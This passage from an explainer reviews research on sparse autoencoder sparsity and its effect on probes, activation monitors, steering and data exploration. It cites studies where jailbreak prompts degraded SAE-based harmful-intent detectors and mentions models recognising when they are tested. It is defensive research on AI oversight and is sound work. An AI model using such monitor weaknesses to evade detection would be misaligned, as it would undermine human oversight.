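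Some evidence points the other way. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one, and the newer random-transformer study also found a larger gap in its smaller models. In other work, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The random-transformer researchers reply that language may be a special case, because many concepts are already rare and tied to particular words in the text. Their main scoring method, fuzzing, is also open to criticism. A judge has to say whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent, and Van der Ben and colleagues found this method unreliable under every change they tested. But a second method gave similar results in the random-transformer study, so the finding doesn't depend on fuzzing alone.

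Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but restricted what the SAE could learn. When they kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point, the average explanation score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. The directions could still move substantially, because they only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start, while two random directions in the same model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the encoder completely, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing would give 0.5. The scores therefore respond to learning, but a high score does not show that an SAE has found the right directions.

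A high score shows that the description predicts which test passages activate the latent, though perhaps mainly for strong activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found significantly lower scores when the test used only random passages and left out the strongest examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) offers a way to check weaker activations. A judge picks the one passage out of five that doesn't activate the latent, and the researchers report the judge's accuracy separately for each level of activation.

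For an explanation to be faithful, the model must also use the latent's direction, and changing it must affect later layers as the description implies. The dictionary as a whole must also leave out little that matters. Scores for individual latents can't show whether these conditions are met, and the two control experiments don't show whether a lower L0 helps meet them. The random-transformer study used only 16 or 32 active latents, and Korznikov and colleagues compared explanation scores only at an L0 of 160.

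## Which sparsity serves probes, monitors and steering best?

People who oversee a language model can use a dictionary to detect a concept they have in mind, to find one they hadn't thought to look for, or to change the model's behavior by intervening on a latent. These uses require the code to have different properties.

Researchers who want to detect a known concept, such as a user's intent to cause harm, can usually collect labeled examples and train a probe. The concept must be recoverable from a weighted sum of the latents, but nobody has to understand the individual latents. When the concept is unknown, researchers have no labels and must notice it while reading the latents. The latents must then be understandable and few enough to read, but still include the concept that matters. To change behavior, researchers add a latent's decoder direction to the activations or set the latent to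 a chosen value. This works only if later layers respond as intended and little else changes.

An L0 that suits one use could therefore be wrong for another. Most tests compare SAEs with other methods rather than SAEs at different L0s, so they are better evidence about dictionaries in general than about how sparse to make them.

### Probes on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text, at the layer where ordinary probes worked best.

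Each SAE probe used only the *k* latents whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, with *k* usually 16 or 128. The probe was a logistic regression (a linear readout that outputs a probability) fitted to those latents. The competing methods used the raw activations and included ordinary logistic regression, a nearest-neighbor method, decision trees and a small neural network. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, which is 0.5 for guessing.

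If researchers try many SAE probes and report only the best test scores, some probes will look better by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing a method for each dataset before seeing the test data, as a practitioner must. They picked the method with the best score on separate validation data and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced, correctly labeled data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

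They had expected dictionaries to help more in difficult conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain on average |
| Unequal classes | "Yes" texts from 5 to 95 percent of the data | No meaningful gain on average |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression on average |
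| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The first three results also held for Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary that had an L0 of 55.

An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed the baseline probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the share fell back to 8.7 percent when they also let the baseline probes combine tokens by learning which ones to attend to, so a dictionary's apparent advantage can come from a weak baseline.

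Newer SAE designs did only slightly better than older ones, and the trend was not statistically significant. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

### Few labels and simple readers

The result for few labels goes against the earlier prediction, drawn from neuroscience, that a sparse code should help a simple reader most when labels are scarce. The example behind that prediction assumed a perfect latent, but real latents are seldom that good. For instance, the best single latent for recognizing actors' names had an AUC of 0.83.

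However, the experiment doesn't fully test the prediction about sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues compared L0 values using up to 1,024 labels, then used the densest dictionary of each width for their main tests with few labels. So we know that high-L0 dictionaries have no general advantage when labels are scarce. A low L0 might still help, but a sparser dictionary would first have to make up for being less accurate when labels are ample.

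In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested a learner much like the simple ones in the neuroscience models. They used 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, and had a language model write 144 training texts for each concept. Their difference-in-means method averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a probe's weights. With equal numbers of both, this is a Hebbian rule, because each weight is proportional to the sum of label (+1 or −1) times activity over the examples.

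This simple rule had an average AUC of 0.942 on the raw, dense activations. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept should have had its own latent, but those latents scored only 0.695. When the researchers instead used the training examples to choose the best latent, the score rose to 0.917. That closed about 90 percent of the gap, so most of the problem was the descriptions rather than the latents.

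Even counting words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone must have made many of the texts easy to classify. The comparison is also between a whole activation vector and a single latent. A more direct test of whether sparsity helps a Hebbian learner would apply difference in means to all the latents at several values of L0.

Monitors also have to detect rare events. If one text in 100 contains the concept, and a detector catches 90 percent of those texts but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, only about 15 percent of its alarms will be correct. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with about 1 percent positive texts, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Latents that fire rarely were not especially good at detecting rare concepts.

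### Different tests, different best values of L0

Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved as the dictionary's L0 rose and as each probe used more latents, while dictionary width hardly mattered. The improvement with L0 fits the earlier prediction that a probe with enough labels should keep gaining from a higher L0 until its performance levels off. As described earlier, probes limited to a few latents did best at an L0 near 200 in two smaller models. Both results count against using very sparse dictionaries for probing.

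Karvonen and colleagues tested a wider range of uses in SAEBench, including how cleanly researchers can remove a concept by setting a few latents to zero. In one test, called spurious correlation removal, a probe has learned to recognize professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so it partly relies on gender. The researchers zero the latents most closely tied to gender and measure how much better the probe then identifies professions.

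Targeted probe perturbation starts with a probe for each of several classes. The researchers zero the latents tied to one class, and the score is high if only that class's probe gets worse. A third test, RAVEL, copies latent values from one token to another to change a single fact. For example, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

These tests favored different values of L0. Chanin later checked how reliable the tests' scores are, partly using artificial data with known features.

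| Test | Best L0 in SAEBench | What Chanin found |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with very few latents | Often moderate, but above 200 for older ReLU SAEs | Reasonably good match with true quality; much steadier with 113 datasets than with five |
| Spurious correlation removal | Moderate | A perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Above 400 | Scores fell during training when 50 or more latents were zeroed |
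| RAVEL | Above 400 | Overall score varied little between runs, but no test against known features was possible |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 packs several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. That agrees with the experiments in which a low L0 blended correlated features. But the result from targeted probe perturbation adds little support, because the score is unreliable. At the usual setting of ten latents, the score had essentially no correlation with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. For spurious correlation removal, better dictionaries scored worse when the test zeroed 50 or more latents.

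The probing evidence is sounder, but probing scores vary little. In Chanin's artificial data, probes with 16 latents were over 99 percent accurate on single features for almost every trained dictionary, although the dictionaries differed considerably in quality. A good probing score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right directions.

Probing also tolerates a high L0 better than some other uses of an SAE. As L0 rose in the artificial data, the directions stayed accurate, but in most SAE designs the latents' on-off pattern matched the true features less well beyond a certain point. A probe can compensate for a latent that fires too often by learning its own threshold. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a latent is active can't do this, nor can a person reading a list of active latents, so both may need a lower L0 than a trained probe, even for the same model and concept.

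### New languages and new jailbreaks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under distribution shift by changing the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The dictionary had an L0 of 114. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a latent described as responding to living rooms had an AUC of more than 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A user could not have predicted this from the latent's description.

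The researchers first suspected that SAE probes failed because they included irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks and didn't help on a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the relevant latents themselves seem to be the main problem.

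In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task much closer to real oversight, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They added jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, to some of the training prompts. They also included requests that only look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The shifted test used different prompt sources, jailbreaks and types of harmless requests that look harmful.

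A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents did much worse. Probes with up to about 20 latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a probe with only a few latents is less able to fit accidental patterns. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half of the gap. It helped most at low values of L0, perhaps because a strict limit on active latents left out concepts that matter mainly in conversations.

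Reconstruction error was partly responsible. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents. This probe scored 0.002 lower than the probe on raw activations on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on the shifted data. Raising L0 reduces reconstruction error, so it might narrow this gap, but it can't add a latent for a concept that lacks one.

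Another possible explanation is that harmful intent isn't a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would give poor results with a small probe. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The test also covered only one task, and it was almost impossible for SAEs to win because the score to beat was 0.999.

Goodfire, an interpretability company that has worked on detecting personal information with SAE probes, argues that such evaluations may underrate SAEs because most use clean labels and little distribution shift. This criticism is fair for many benchmarks but applies less to these two studies, since one deliberately flipped labels and both changed the test data. Still, eight altered datasets and one safety task are a small sample of the conditions a monitor will encounter.

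### A good detector can be a poor steering direction

Wu and colleagues also used the concepts in AxBench to steer the models' answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

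| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with a matching description | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

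Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. One reason is that the best weights for detecting a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. In the earlier example of two features 60 degrees apart, the best probe for the first is at right angles to the second. Adding that probe's weights to the activation, scaled to length one, adds 1.15 of the first feature and subtracts 0.58 of the second. Adding the first feature's direction instead would not change the second. Similarly, choosing SAE latents by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but not steering.

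Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad descriptions of latents made SAEs look worse than they are. They compared when each latent fired with the topic tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange sites, and kept the latents that best matched a tag. On several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

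Jørgensen and Hansen also compared sparser dictionaries, with an L0 of about 10, to denser ones. They found little difference in steering and conclude that a low L0 may not be crucial. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that more interpretable latents tend to steer somewhat better, most clearly in sparse JumpReLU dictionaries.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result may be compatible with the evidence that an L0 far below 200 blends features, even though a blended direction should also push the model toward unrelated concepts. They kept at most the 50 best matches between latents and tags in each test and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. They also left out rare tags, and latents for common topics may be cleaner than most. The ratings would not reveal a small unwanted change as long as the answer was fluent and on topic. Their experiment shows that some latents steer well at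 either L0, but someone who needs to control one particular concept can't choose from whichever latents happen to work.

Readability may also be the wrong criterion for choosing features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. Two features could have equally clear descriptions but differ in how strongly they affect the rest of the model.

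### Finding what nobody thought to label

Even the researchers who reported poor results for detection found SAEs useful for exploring data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts in their data were all instructions, so a probe that only detected question marks could have scored well. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the main tests. That also helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

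Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries in two datasets. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text led them to examine a well-known grammar dataset, where the majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. On those examples, the latent matched the language models more often than an ordinary probe did. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another latent revealed that the AI texts usually ended with a period, while the human texts often ended with a space.

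In both cases, the researchers later found that they could have reached the same conclusion by looking at the sentences or tokens an ordinary probe responded to most. But someone has to choose a question before training a probe, while a dictionary can show many possible differences between two sets of texts at once, with descriptions already attached. Smith and colleagues point out that the dictionary need not come from the model under study if the aim is only to find problems in the data.

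The best L0 for discovery is largely untested. Explanation scores and people's limited reading time both favor a low L0. But missing features are a greater danger than false readings, because a person who is exploring can check and discard a false lead but has no way to check a concept that the dictionary left out. This is an argument against the lowest L0 values. Ranking latents by how much they differ between two sets of texts also reduces reading time, since the reader doesn't have to examine every active latent.

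### What laboratories now do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized basic SAE research in 2025, partly because of the harmful-intent results. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating mysterious failures, and recommended more work on SAEs' known faults and less on improving reconstruction at a given L0. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, described how the team had more broadly moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and toward solving specific safety problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell that it is being tested.

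Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they work together, but it now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that examine a model's activations directly.

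Some newer tools for reading activations don't require choosing an L0. Anthropic has trained Claude to describe its own internal activity in ordinary language, so people can read sentences instead of a list of latents. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This version is a single linear map at each layer, so it has no limit on active latents to set.

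Anthropic's research still includes SAEs. The June 2026 edition of its *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool and introduces a version that works with averages over a whole turn of conversation. Averaging could reduce the number of latents a reader has to examine in a long conversation far more than a modest change in L0 would.
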